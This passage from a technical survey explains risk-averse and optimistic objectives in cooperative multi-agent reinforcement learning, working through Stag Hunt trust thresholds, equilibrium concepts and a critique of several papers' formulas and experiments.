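The same value comes out of a different calculation, in which the agent imagines an adversary who controls the partner. The adversary replaces the partner's policy x with some other policy p in order to hurt the agent, but pays a penalty for moving away from x. Qu and colleagues define the risk-averse value in this form:

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + KL(p, x)/τ }.

Here E_p[u] is the agent's average payoff if the partner follows p. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

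KL(p, x) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/x(a) ).

The divergence is zero if p and x are the same and positive otherwise. If x is the partner who hunts stag 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.15 for a partner who does so 70% of the time, 0.51 for one who does so half the time, and 2.30 for one who always hunts hare. A large τ makes the penalty small, so the adversary can move further from x and the agent must guard against worse behaviour.

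The adversary's best choice is

p*(a) = x(a) exp(−τu(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ x(a) exp(−τu(a)).

The adversary starts from the partner's real habits and shifts probability towards the actions that are bad for the agent. To check that nothing does better, insert the definition of p* into KL(p, p*) and rearrange, which gives

E_p[u] + KL(p, x)/τ = −(1/τ) log Z + KL(p, p*)/τ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so the minimum is −(1/τ) log Z, the entropic value from before.

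With the 90% partner and τ = 1, the imagined partner hunts stag only 14% of the time. The stag hunter's average payoff with this imagined partner is 0.57, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.58 gives 2.15.

The KL divergence is one of many possible penalties. Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that every *convex risk measure* has an adversary form with some penalty, a result on which Mazumdar and colleagues build. A convex risk measure rates risks under three conditions: a payoff that is never worse must not count as riskier, adding a sure point to a payoff must lower its risk by exactly one point, and a weighted average of two payoffs must not be riskier than the same weighted average of their separate risks. Choosing a form of risk aversion thus amounts to choosing how heavily to penalize the adversary for each deviation by the partner.

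The adversary in these formulas is a mathematical construct and needs no training. Some training methods instead use an actual adversary, a second policy that learns to act as the bad partner.

### What the valuation guarantees

Because V is a minimum over all policies p, it can't exceed the value of the same expression for any particular partner q. So V ≤ E_q[u] + KL(q, x)/τ, and therefore

E_q[u] ≥ V − KL(q, x)/τ.

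The agent's average payoff with any partner q is at least the risk-averse value minus a penalty for how far q is from the trained partner x. The table shows this bound for the stag hunter whose partner hunted stag 90% of the time in training, again at τ = 1.

| New partner hunts stag | KL divergence from the trained partner | Guaranteed average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.15 | 3.60 |
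| 70% | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 14% | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0% | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The guarantee is exact for the partner that the adversary would have picked and too low for the others. In the last row it adds no information, because no payoff in the game is below zero.

The inequality holds for every policy and every τ, including policies trained without a risk-averse objective. A researcher can therefore take a trained agent and look for the τ that gives the best guarantee against a given amount of deviation. For the 70% partner, the best τ is about 0.34, which raises the guarantee from 2.00 to 2.80, the true average.

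Risk-averse training helps because the deduction KL(q, x)/τ does not depend on the agent's own policy. With the trained partner held fixed, the policy with the highest V therefore has the highest guarantee against every new partner. In the example, stag has a V of 2.15 and hare a V of 2, so at τ = 1 the guarantee for stag is 0.15 higher in every row. A higher guarantee does not ensure a higher actual return, and hare is still the better choice against a partner who never hunts stag.

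This guarantee limits how far the return can fall as the partner changes, but the return may be low to begin with. For example, an agent that earns −5 with every partner has a V of −5 and is perfectly robust. V is also never higher than the average return with the trained partner, so an agent can score well on the guarantee by giving up the risky part of its return before the partner changes.

The guarantee is also much stronger for a familiar partner's occasional slips than for a stranger's different conventions. Suppose a Hanabi player's trained partner reacts to a hint in a particular way 0.1% of the time, while a stranger with another convention always reacts that way. The divergence for this decision is log 1000, or 6.9. Divergences add up over successive decisions, so after four such hints the deduction at τ = 1 is 27.6 points, more than the perfect score of 25. A risk-averse agent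 may still do well with the stranger, but the guarantee would not be the reason.

### Actions the trained partner never takes

The adversary multiplies the partner's real probabilities by a factor, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. In terms of the penalty, the KL divergence is infinite if p uses an action that x never uses. At τ = 1, stag has the following values as the trained partner becomes more reliable:

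| Trained partner hunts stag | Average payoff from stag | Risk-averse value | Imagined partner hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.60 | 2.15 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.96 | 3.57 | 64% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

In the last row the agent is no longer cautious, even with a larger τ. It values stag at 4, as a risk-neutral agent would, and both agents would lose equally in a test where the partner deviates 30% of the time. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to the KL divergence, which gives no protection against actions that nobody takes at the equilibrium.

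The problem is serious for cooperative training because good partners tend to become predictable. Two agents that practise together for a long time stop making mistakes, so each has less and less reason to prepare for the other's. A risk-averse objective of this type protects an agent only if its training partner keeps acting somewhat randomly, either through deliberate slips or because its training objective rewards random behaviour.

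### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues build that randomness into their definition of an equilibrium. Each agent maximizes

V + ε × (entropy of its own policy),

where the *entropy* of a policy y is −Σ y(a) log y(a). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely, so a larger entropy weight ε makes the agent more random. A *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, or RQE, is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could raise this sum by changing its own policy alone. (Gonzales and colleagues use the letter ε for the inverse of this weight.)

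The name comes from *quantal response equilibrium*, which economists use to describe people who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. If τ is close to 0, the agents are no longer cautious and the RQE is a quantal response equilibrium, in which an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(u/ε), where u is now the average payoff of that action. If ε also goes to 0, the agents stop making mistakes and the RQE becomes a Nash equilibrium. If τ is very large and ε very small, each agent plays a *security strategy*, the policy with the best worst-case payoff, which is hare in the Stag Hunt.

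In this last limit, the agents play the security strategy only if ε stays positive while τ grows and ε shrinks afterwards. If ε is exactly 0, two agents who always hunt stag are in equilibrium at any τ, because each gives zero probability to the other hunting hare.

If the agent always hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4 to a risk-neutral partner and hunting hare is worth 2. If the partner responds with entropy weight ε, which sets how random its choice is, the odds that it hunts hare are exp(−2/ε) to 1.

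| Entropy weight ε | Partner hunts stag | Average payoff from stag | Value of stag at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 3.52 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 3.93 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 99.995% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At ε = 0.2 the partner could take either action, but it hunts hare only about once in 22,000 times, and the agent's caution disappears to two decimal places. At ε = 1 stag is worth no more than a hare. The same τ can make an agent very cautious or barely cautious, depending on the entropy weight, so a paper needs to report both τ and the entropy weight to describe how cautious its agents are.

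An agent with a random policy can apply risk aversion before or after averaging over its own choices. *Action-dependent* risk aversion takes the risk-averse value of each action and then averages these values. *Aggregate* risk aversion averages the payoffs first and then takes the risk-averse value over the remaining variation. Suppose that both players get 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, and that the partner tosses a coin. Either action alone yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, which has a risk-averse value of 0.38 at τ = 1. If the agent also tosses a coin, its expected payoff is 0.5 whatever the partner does, so the aggregate value of its policy is 0.5, while the action-dependent value is still 0.38. Aggregate risk aversion can therefore reward an agent for randomizing as a hedge. Qu and colleagues use the aggregate form, and Mazumdar and colleagues concentrate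 on it because it is easier to analyse.

### When an RQE is easy to compute

No known algorithm quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every game, even with only two players. Mazumdar and colleagues show that a large class of RQE doesn't have this problem. They also show that for an RQE to be in this class, the players must be both cautious and random enough, whatever the payoffs are.

Their proof treats the imagined adversaries as players, which turns a two-player game into a four-player game. Each adversary tries to raise its own player's loss. All four use *no-regret learning*, meaning that over many rounds each does about as well as the best fixed policy would have done in hindsight. If the parameters are right, the average policies from this learning are an equilibrium, which is not the case in most games. This works because a player's loss and its adversary's loss contain the same payoffs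 with opposite signs, so the payoffs cancel when the two losses are added, leaving only terms for caution and randomness.

The condition for two players is

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁*ξ₂*.

The adversary's penalty curves upward as a function of the other player's policy, and ξ₁* is the smallest weight at which the term that makes the other player random cancels this curvature. The penalty must also be convex in both policies together. In convenient cases ξ* is 1/τ. For two identical players the condition is then ετ ≥ 1, so agents that make almost no random mistakes have to be very cautious. With ε = 0.2, for example, τ has to be at least 5, and at τ = 5 playing stag with a 90% reliable partner is worth only 0.46.

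*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, works out two convenient cases. One combines the KL penalty with a *log-barrier*, a term that severely punishes an agent for letting the probability of any action approach zero. The other combines entropy with the *reverse* KL divergence, in which p and x trade places. Qu and colleagues instead combine the KL penalty with entropy. No finite ξ* exists for this pair, because the curvature of the KL penalty grows too fast as the partner's probability of some action approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these equilibria are easy to find, although learning algorithms may still find them in practice.

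The result also doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. With τ near 0 and ε = 0.5, the Stag Hunt still has three equilibria. Both players mostly hunt stag in one, mostly hunt hare in another, and choose between the two with equal probability in the third. Whether small errors in the estimated payoffs would shift an equilibrium is a separate question.

With more than two players the condition is stricter, because each player's ε must be at least the sum of the ξ* values that result from the other players' risk aversion. If each value is again 1/τ, a team of n identical agents needs ε ≥ (n − 1)/τ, so five agents with τ = 5 need an entropy weight of 0.8. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the method to tasks with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) covers two-player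 tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less, and gives a learning algorithm that provably converges to an RQE.

If the agents don't know the environment, they have to learn it from samples. The theory then assumes a simulator that can start from any situation with any combination of actions. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five agents with six actions each already have 7,776. This setting is very different from the one in which neural networks learn to play Overcooked.

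Mazumdar and colleagues also compared the class of easy equilibria with human behaviour in 13 simple laboratory games. For each game, they found parameters within the class that reproduce people's average play to within 1%. This shows that the condition allows human-like play, but not that people reason this way, because the model has four parameters and average play in a game with two players and two actions consists of only two numbers.

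### A version that reaches unused actions

Lanzetti and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. The adversary may choose, without penalty, any policy within a distance r of the partner's real policy. A *strategically robust equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each agent's policy maximizes its average payoff against the worst partner policy within this distance. At r = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium, and when r is large enough to include every policy, the agents play security strategies.

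They measure the distance between two policies by *optimal transport*. They treat a policy's probabilities as piles of earth, one for each action, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one policy's piles into the other's. Earth can be moved to a place where there was none, so the adversary can use actions that the partner never takes. The designer sets how much work it takes to move earth between each pair of actions, and can make confusing two similar actions add little distance and confusing two very different ones add a lot.

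If all the costs are 1, the distance is the share of probability that moves. A partner who always hunts stag may then hunt hare with any probability up to r. Stag is worth 4(1 − r) to a cautious agent, so at r = 0.1 it is worth 3.6, compared with 4 in the KL version. With such a partner, r plays the same role as the deviation rate δ in a worst-case test. A designer who expects the partner to fail at most one time in ten can set r to 0.1, but would find it harder to translate that expectation into a value of τ.

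Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the idea with a self-driving car that approaches a father and daughter at the side of the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The car gains most by maintaining its speed while the family waits, somewhat less by slowing down, and nothing by stopping. If the family crosses while the car maintains its speed, the car's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100. The game has three Nash equilibria. In one the car maintains its speed and the family waits, in another the car stops and the family crosses, and in the third they choose at random.

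The equilibria change as r increases:

| Distance r | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 0.03 | the same three types as the Nash equilibria |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | car slows down and family waits; car stops and family crosses; a random one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | car slows down and family waits |
| 0.66 and above | car stops and family waits |

Slowing down while the family waits is not a Nash equilibrium, because a car that is certain the family will wait does better by driving on. Slowing down also differs from the security strategy of stopping, which leaves both sides waiting. But once 3% of families step into the road, a car that slows down has a higher average payoff than one that maintains its speed, and its payoff varies less. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would also slow down, but did not test this.

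The KL version without an entropy term would leave the first Nash equilibrium in place at every degree of risk aversion, because the family always waits in that equilibrium and the car's imagined adversary can't make them cross. An entropy term would help only if it made the family cross often enough to change the car's behaviour.

Gonzales and colleagues point out that the equilibrium defined by Lanzetti and colleagues is a special case of an RQE, in which the penalty is zero inside the distance r and infinite outside it. Their proof that an RQE exists doesn't cover this case, because it requires a penalty that changes gradually. Lanzetti and colleagues prove separately that a strategically robust equilibrium exists whenever the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium hold.

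Computing one is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium, but that can itself be hard, and they give no condition that makes the computation easy, as there is for some RQE. They conjecture that more robustness might make it easier but leave the question open. Their examples with discrete actions are also small, with at most four choices per player. Qu and colleagues chose the KL divergence partly because standard training programs already use it, so adding caution takes only minor code changes.

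## The Stag Hunt: robustness by choosing the action that needs no partner

Hunting hare yields 2 whatever the partner does, so it is the most direct way for an agent to protect itself against partner deviations. A risk-averse agent switches to hare sooner than a risk-neutral one, and the entropic valuation gives the exact point at which an agent switches.

### How much trust a cautious player needs

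Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. With payoffs of 4 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hare, the risk-averse value of stag is

−(1/τ) log( p exp(−4τ) + 1 − p ).

The agent hunts stag if this value is at least 2. Multiplying both sides by −τ and taking exponentials gives

p exp(−4τ) + 1 − p ≤ exp(−2τ), and so p ≥ (1 − exp(−2τ)) / (1 − exp(−4τ)).

The denominator equals (1 − exp(−2τ))(1 + exp(−2τ)), so the condition simplifies to

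p ≥ 1 / (1 + exp(−2τ)).

| Degree of risk aversion τ | Partner must hunt stag at least | Average payoff from stag at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 3.52 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.93 |

At τ = 2, the agent chooses a sure 2 points over an average of 3.92 when its partner fails to turn up for just one hunt in fifty.

The same steps work for other payoffs. If a joint stag hunt pays r_c, hare pays r_h and hunting stag alone pays r_s, the partner must hunt stag with probability at least

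(1 − exp(−τ(r_h − r_s))) / (1 − exp(−τ(r_c − r_s))).

As τ approaches 0, this becomes the risk-neutral threshold p* = (r_h − r_s)/(r_c − r_s), and as τ grows, the threshold rises toward 1. Any risk-averse valuation, entropic or not, puts an uncertain payoff at or below its average and leaves a sure payoff unchanged, so it can make stag less attractive relative to hare but never more.

Caution changes the agent's choice only if p lies between the risk-neutral and risk-averse thresholds, and in that range stag has the higher average payoff. An agent that knows how reliable its partner is therefore never raises its average return in this game by being cautious. Caution can raise it only if the partner becomes much less reliable after training. Suppose the training partner hunts stag 85% of the time. A risk-neutral agent hunts stag and earns 3.4 on average, while an agent with τ = 1 hunts hare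 and earns 2. If the partner then switches to hare at a deviation rate of 0.3, it still hunts stag 59.5% of the time, and the stag hunter earns 2.38. The hare hunter earns more only once the deviation rate exceeds 0.41.

These thresholds take the partner's behaviour as given. When both players are cautious, each one's caution also makes it a worse partner for the other. This effect is large in the risk-averse quantal response equilibria (RQE) of the Stag Hunt. At an entropy weight of 0.5, two risk-neutral players have an equilibrium in which both hunt stag 98% of the time. In a numerical solution that applies risk aversion after averaging over the agent's own choices, every symmetric equilibrium in which the players mostly hunt stag disappears once τ exceeds about 0.28. At that τ, a player facing a partner with fixed habits would need only 64% trust to hunt stag. But when both players respond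 to each other, each one's slips lower the value of stag for the other, who then slips more often. At τ = 1, the only remaining symmetric equilibrium has both players hunting hare 98% of the time.

Laboratory experiments suggest that risk attitudes are one of several influences on people's choices too. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, let students choose between a sure amount of money and an amount they received only if enough others also took the risk. Students' willingness to rely on the others was related to the risk aversion they showed in a lottery. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People hunted stag more often in games with a lower risk-neutral threshold, even when the researchers controlled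 for risk preferences. A person who chooses hare may therefore be averse to risk or may expect the partner to choose hare.

### Whether a hare hunter cooperates

The hare hunter is perfectly robust if we measure robustness by how much of its own return it keeps when its partner deviates. But it would earn the same 2 points without a partner, and it adds nothing to what the partner could earn alone. Hunting hare is therefore not a cooperative policy, even though the task allows cooperation.

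If the agent cares about the team's return, the return from hunting hare also depends on the partner. When the agent hunts stag, the team earns 8 if the partner joins in and 2 if not, or 2 + 6p on average. When the agent hunts hare, the team earns 2 if the partner hunts stag and 4 if the partner hunts hare, or 4 − 2p on average, which falls as the partner becomes more willing to hunt stag. Hunting stag is better for the team when p exceeds one quarter.

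Applying the entropic valuation to the team's return gives the condition

p/(1 − p) ≥ (1 − exp(−2τ)) / (1 − exp(−6τ)).

| τ | Trust needed when cautious about own payoff | Trust needed when cautious about team return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 1 | 88% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |

If an agent values the team's return, it needs at most 50% trust in its partner to hunt stag, even if it is extremely cautious, because the worst team outcome is 2 points whether it hunts stag or hare. Risk aversion therefore pushes agents towards hare mainly when each considers only its own payoff. Methods such as RMIX and RiskQ apply risk aversion to the whole team's return, which gives an agent less reason to abandon a willing partner, although the exact numbers would differ under their risk measures.

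Sometimes the safe action does protect both players, as action 3 does in Forkel and colleagues' three-action game. With a stranger, even a risk-neutral agent chooses it, because its guaranteed payoff of 1 beats the average of 0 from guessing the stranger's convention. Risk aversion changes the choice when the partner is more familiar. If the partner follows one convention 90% of the time, the agent averages 1.6 by following it too, so a risk-neutral agent does that. A risk-averse agent with τ = 1 still chooses action 3, because it would need the partner to follow the convention about 97% of the time.

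Many tasks, such as Hanabi, contain no action of this kind.

### The claim that caution destroys cooperation

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that risk aversion makes cooperation harder to keep. Two agents learn the Stag Hunt together, and each is an unreliable partner because its policy changes as it learns. If trust falls below the threshold p*, hare becomes the better reply and further learning moves the agents away from stag. A higher threshold therefore shrinks the region in which cooperation survives.

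Their first result concerns an agent that values stag at its average payoff minus β times its standard deviation. Here a positive β means risk aversion. With Δ = r_c − r_s, the standard deviation of the payoff from stag is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the threshold rises to

p* + β√(p*(1 − p*))/Δ.

The division by Δ is a mistake. Setting the risk-averse value of stag equal to the payoff from hare gives

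r_s + pΔ − βΔ√(p(1 − p)) = r_h.

Subtracting r_s and dividing by Δ gives p − β√(p(1 − p)) = p*, so for a small β the threshold is about p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)). In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 2 and 0, a β of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, but the printed formula gives 0.525. Multiplying all payoffs by ten confirms the mistake, because the average and standard deviation both grow tenfold and the agent's choice stays the same, but the printed shift shrinks to a tenth.

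Ganguly and colleagues present this valuation as an approximation to *entropic value-at-risk*, the average payoff with the worst partner within a fixed KL divergence of the real one. The approximation is poor even for normally distributed payoffs, for which the exact measure would multiply the standard deviation by √(2 log(1/(1 − β))), or 0.67 at β = 0.2. That measure is also defined only for β up to 1, where it equals the pure worst case, but one of their experiments uses β = 2.

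None of this affects the direction of the result, which the exact entropic threshold confirms.

### Whether damped updates help

As a remedy, Ganguly and colleagues propose to apply caution to the learning updates instead of the payoffs. In the standard method, an agent compares each reward with a baseline b, a reference value such as its average reward. It raises the probability of the action it took if the reward was above b and lowers it if the reward was below b. Their method multiplies this difference by a damping factor whenever the agent has hunted stag:

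k = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts stag. The damping is strongest when p̂ is one half, the point at which the partner is least predictable. Updates after hunting hare stay as they are. The idea is that a few missed hunts should not push the agent away from stag.

Ganguly and colleagues claim that this lowers the threshold to p* − βp*(1 − p*)/Δ. Whether it does depends on the baseline. Suppose that the agent hunts stag with probability y and that stag pays Q on average. If the agent learns by adjusting the log-odds of stag, log(y/(1 − y)), the average update is proportional to

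y(1 − y) [ k(Q − b) − (r_h − b) ].

Without damping, k is 1 and b cancels, so the agent moves towards stag whenever Q exceeds r_h. With damping, b no longer cancels. Setting the bracket to zero and substituting Q = r_s + pΔ gives the new threshold:

p = p* − β p(1 − p)(b − r_h)/Δ.

The threshold falls if the baseline is higher than the hare payoff, stays the same if the two are equal, and rises if the baseline is lower. For small β, the published formula holds only when the baseline exceeds the hare payoff by exactly one point.

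A common baseline is the agent's current average reward, b = yQ + (1 − y)r_h. The bracket then becomes

(Q − r_h) [ y + k(1 − y) ].

The second factor is always positive, so the sign of the update depends only on whether Q exceeds r_h, as it does without damping. With this baseline, damping slows learning but doesn't change the threshold. The slowdown is very small when the agent already hunts stag almost always, because y is then close to 1.

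The algorithm in the paper uses the mean of past rewards instead, so its effect depends on the agent's history. These are the thresholds in the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 2 and 0 at β = 1:

| Baseline b | Typical history | Trust needed for stag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stag hunts succeeded | 38% |
| 2 | The agent hunted hare | 50% |
| 1 | Many stag hunts failed | 56% |
| Current average reward | Any | 50% |

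After a long run of successful hunts, damping can keep an agent hunting stag through a period when its partner is unreliable. This protection fades as failed hunts lower the mean of past rewards. If the partner hunts stag 40% of the time, the agent averages 1.6 by hunting stag and would average 2 by hunting hare. The team's average return is still higher with stag, at 4.4 compared with 3.2. If an agent's early hunts mostly failed, damping instead makes stag harder to learn.

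Ganguly and colleagues also tabulate predicted thresholds for three games at β = 1, but two of the three disagree with their own formula. For a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the table lists a drop from 0.70 to 0.58, while the formula gives a drop to 0.679. For the game they call Chicken, the table lists 0.45 and the formula gives 0.552. The column labelled as growth of the cooperative region actually contains the percentage drop in the threshold. It lists 17% for the Stag Hunt, but the formula implies that the region grows by 7%.

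### The experiments on damping

In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning method, and with two versions that included their damping factor. The partner drew a new random policy at each step. PPO alone hunted stag about 63% of the time. The researchers then added further noise to the partner's policy, with these results:

| Training | How often the agent hunted stag |
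|---|---|
| Amplified stag updates (β = −1) | about 10% |
| Plain PPO | about 75% |
| Damped stag updates (β = 1) | above 92% |

The differences are large, but the theory doesn't explain them. The damping factor can't fall below 0.8 at β = 1, so it weakens an update by at most a fifth, and at β = −1 it strengthens one by at most a third. Changes this small could move an agent from one action to the other only if the two gave nearly the same average reward, or if chance differences between training runs had a large effect. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs. PPO also normally uses an estimate of the current expected return as its baseline, in which case damping shouldn't change the threshold.

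The partner in this experiment doesn't learn, so the test leaves out the process that, according to the paper, causes the loss of cooperation, in which two learning agents unsettle each other. The paper also doesn't state the experiment's payoffs, so it is unclear whether hunting stag was the right choice. If the partner's random policies favour neither action, it hunts stag half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, hunting stag would then yield 0 on average and hunting hare 2, and the agent that hunted stag most often would have the lowest return.

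Inconsistent labels for β make the results harder to interpret. According to the theoretical part, a positive β is risk-averse and damps stag updates. In the main experiment, however, β = 1 is labelled risk-seeking and β = −1 risk-averse. In a further experiment in the appendix, positive β is again labelled risk-averse. Agents with β = 1 or 2 in that experiment hunted stag only about half the time when partner noise was 40%, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%.

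The most likely explanation is that β controls how strongly the agent damps its updates in the main experiment, but how cautiously it values returns in the appendix. If so, the appendix supports the first claim, that caution about returns makes agents give up stag. It also contradicts the paper's account of ordinary learning, since the risk-neutral agents kept cooperating under the heaviest noise. That account is weak in any case, because its formula for the collapse of cooperation approaches the threshold from above and never crosses it.

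The version that Ganguly and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026 has the same threshold formulas, conflicting labels and main results. In it, they explain more clearly that the method is for agents that have already learned to cooperate, which fits the effect of a high baseline. But they also say that the damping factor approaches zero when the partner is least predictable, whereas it is 0.8 at β = 1.

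The workshop version helps to clear up another puzzle, the choice of β. Both versions bound the expected loss by

W(1 − exp(−βr)) + C exp(β)/T,

where W is the gain available from cooperation, r measures how far the partner's policy can vary, C is a constant and T is the number of training rounds. Both terms grow with β, so the best β would be zero. The workshop text, however, says that the first term falls as β grows. If that term is W exp(−βr), setting the derivative to zero gives exactly the optimal β that the paper prints, log(WrT/C)/(1 + r). The bound as printed is therefore probably a slip. Correcting it makes the optimum consistent, but it doesn't repair the claim that damping lowers the threshold whatever the baseline.

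### The case for optimism about partners

If caution makes agents give up on stag, the opposite attitude might help them find it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the imagined adversary of risk-averse training with an imagined helper. The helper changes policies to raise the agent's return and pays a penalty for every departure from the real ones:

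V = max over p of { E_p[u] − KL(p, x)/β }.

Here β is the degree of optimism, p is the helper's policy and x is the real one. The result is the entropic valuation with τ = −β, so optimism and caution lie on one scale. In the Stag Hunt with private payoffs, the trust threshold at τ = −1 is 12%, far below the risk-neutral 50%. (In the method of Zhang and colleagues all agents receive the same reward, and the helper may change the whole team's actions, so its thresholds would be different.)

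Optimism can help agents learn to cooperate. Early in training, partners try many actions at random, so an action that needs a partner looks bad on average even if it is the best one for a competent pair. Agents then settle on a safer action, a problem known as *relative overgeneralization*. An optimistic agent counters this by giving more weight to the times its partner happened to do the right thing. Researchers had pursued this idea for years with simpler rules, such as hysteretic Q-learning, in which an agent learns more from good surprises than from bad ones.

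Zhang and colleagues tested their version on a small grid. Each of two agents has a position from 1 to 4 and can stay or move one step, with positions 4 and 1 next to each other. The best joint position is (2, 2), but if one agent slips to a neighbouring position, both lose 10 points. The joint position (4, 4) pays less and is less sensitive to slips. Risk-neutral learning mostly ended at (4, 4) and optimistic learning at (2, 2). The calculation used exact values instead of samples, so sampling luck did not affect these results.

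In a second task, two agents tilt a table together to keep a ball at its centre. Over ten training runs, the most optimistic agents scored 169.2 on average (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 167.9 (2.0) for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 (4.1) for independent learning. The optimistic agents' gain over independent learning is about 1% and only one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The smaller spread between their runs is more interesting because it suggests that optimism makes learning more reliable.

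Neither task included a partner who deviates after training. Optimism helped agents reach the more rewarding equilibrium on the grid, but that equilibrium is also more fragile. An agent that learned to hunt stag through optimism loses as much as any other stag hunter when its partner fails to appear.

This kind of optimism disappears once policies are deterministic, for the same reason that caution based on the KL penalty does. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every starting situation is possible, the deterministic policies at which their learning method can come to rest are exactly the deterministic Nash equilibria. Optimism therefore affects which equilibrium the agents find, but it doesn't create or remove deterministic equilibria.

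Agents may do best to use optimism only for exploration. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that risk-seeking agents outperformed others in a single-decision game. According to the paper, this doesn't generally carry over to long, complex tasks, where agents eventually have to use what they have learned instead of continuing to seek high rewards.

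An agent can also be optimistic about its teammates without being optimistic about chance events. In *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced DRIMA, a method with separate risk settings for teammates and the environment. They argue that optimism makes sense for teammates, because they can adapt to the agent, but not for the environment, which can't. They tested DRIMA in small battles from the computer game StarCraft, where each agent on a team controls one unit.

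Some of these experiments come close to a real test of partner deviations. Son and colleagues trained teams normally, then made some agents act randomly or adversarially only during testing. They report that DRIMA still performed well in these battles. This counts against the idea that only caution about partners produces robustness. But because DRIMA can be set to different degrees of risk towards teammates and the environment, the result doesn't prove that optimism was the cause.

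Liu, Guo and Fang (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, trained agents to be optimistic and gave them a way to recognize bad partners later. They used a ten-round Stag Hunt in which hunting stag together gives each player 2, hunting hare gives 1 and hunting stag alone gives −10. With these payoffs, a risk-neutral player should hunt stag only if it is at least about 92% sure that its partner will too. During training, the agents received a bonus for trying actions with a chance of a high return, and the bonus shrank over time. These agents learned to hunt stag in every round, while agents trained with five other methods settled on safe strategies.

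The agents also learned to predict their partner's actions, and they continued to improve these predictions in the test phase, when they received no rewards. The predictions and the choice of action share part of a neural network, so adjusting to a new partner could also change what the agent did. Liu and colleagues compared agents with and without this partner model. The last row shows, for comparison, what an agent would earn by hunting hare in every round.

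| Policy | Return with a cooperative partner | Return with a partner who hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic training alone | 20 | −100 |
| Optimistic training and partner model | 20 | 0.65 |
| Always hare | 10 | 10 |

Without the partner model, the agent kept hunting stag alone for all ten rounds. With the model, it did so in fewer than one round per game on average. When some partners cooperate and the rest always hunt hare, the agent without the model beats an agent that always hunts hare only if more than 92% of partners cooperate. With the model, the threshold falls to just over 48%. In this game, recognizing the partner gives most of the protection of hunting hare and keeps the full return from cooperation.

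The method requires repeated rounds and observation of the partner's actions, so it can't help in a single meeting. It was also much less effective in a grid game in which two agents had to catch a monster together and an agent that met it alone lost 10 points. With uncooperative partners, the partner model improved the average return only from −15.0 to −12.1.

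## Shared work: robustness by contributing more

A hare hunter is safe from its partner's failures because it stays out of the joint task. In other shared tasks, an agent can get the same safety by doing the work itself, since a slacking partner then can't leave it undone. Qu and colleagues have proved two theorems showing that caution makes an agent contribute more in such tasks, but both depend on the kind of work the agents share.

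### The volunteer game

One of the examples that Qu and colleagues give is a game in which two players each decide whether to volunteer. Both receive 1 if at least one of them volunteers and nothing if neither does. Volunteering has a private cost of 0.4. A player's own payoffs are therefore:

| | Partner volunteers | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Leave it to the partner** | 1 | 0 |

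A volunteer earns 0.6 whatever the partner does, just as a hare hunter always earns 2. A free-rider earns nothing with another free-rider. With a volunteer who fails at rate δ, a free-rider earns 1 − δ on average, which is more than a volunteer earns as long as δ is below 40%.

The formula for trust in the Stag Hunt also applies here, with free-riding in the place of stag. An agent with degree of risk aversion τ leaves the work to its partner only if the partner volunteers with probability at least

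(1 − exp(−0.6τ)) / (1 − exp(−τ)).

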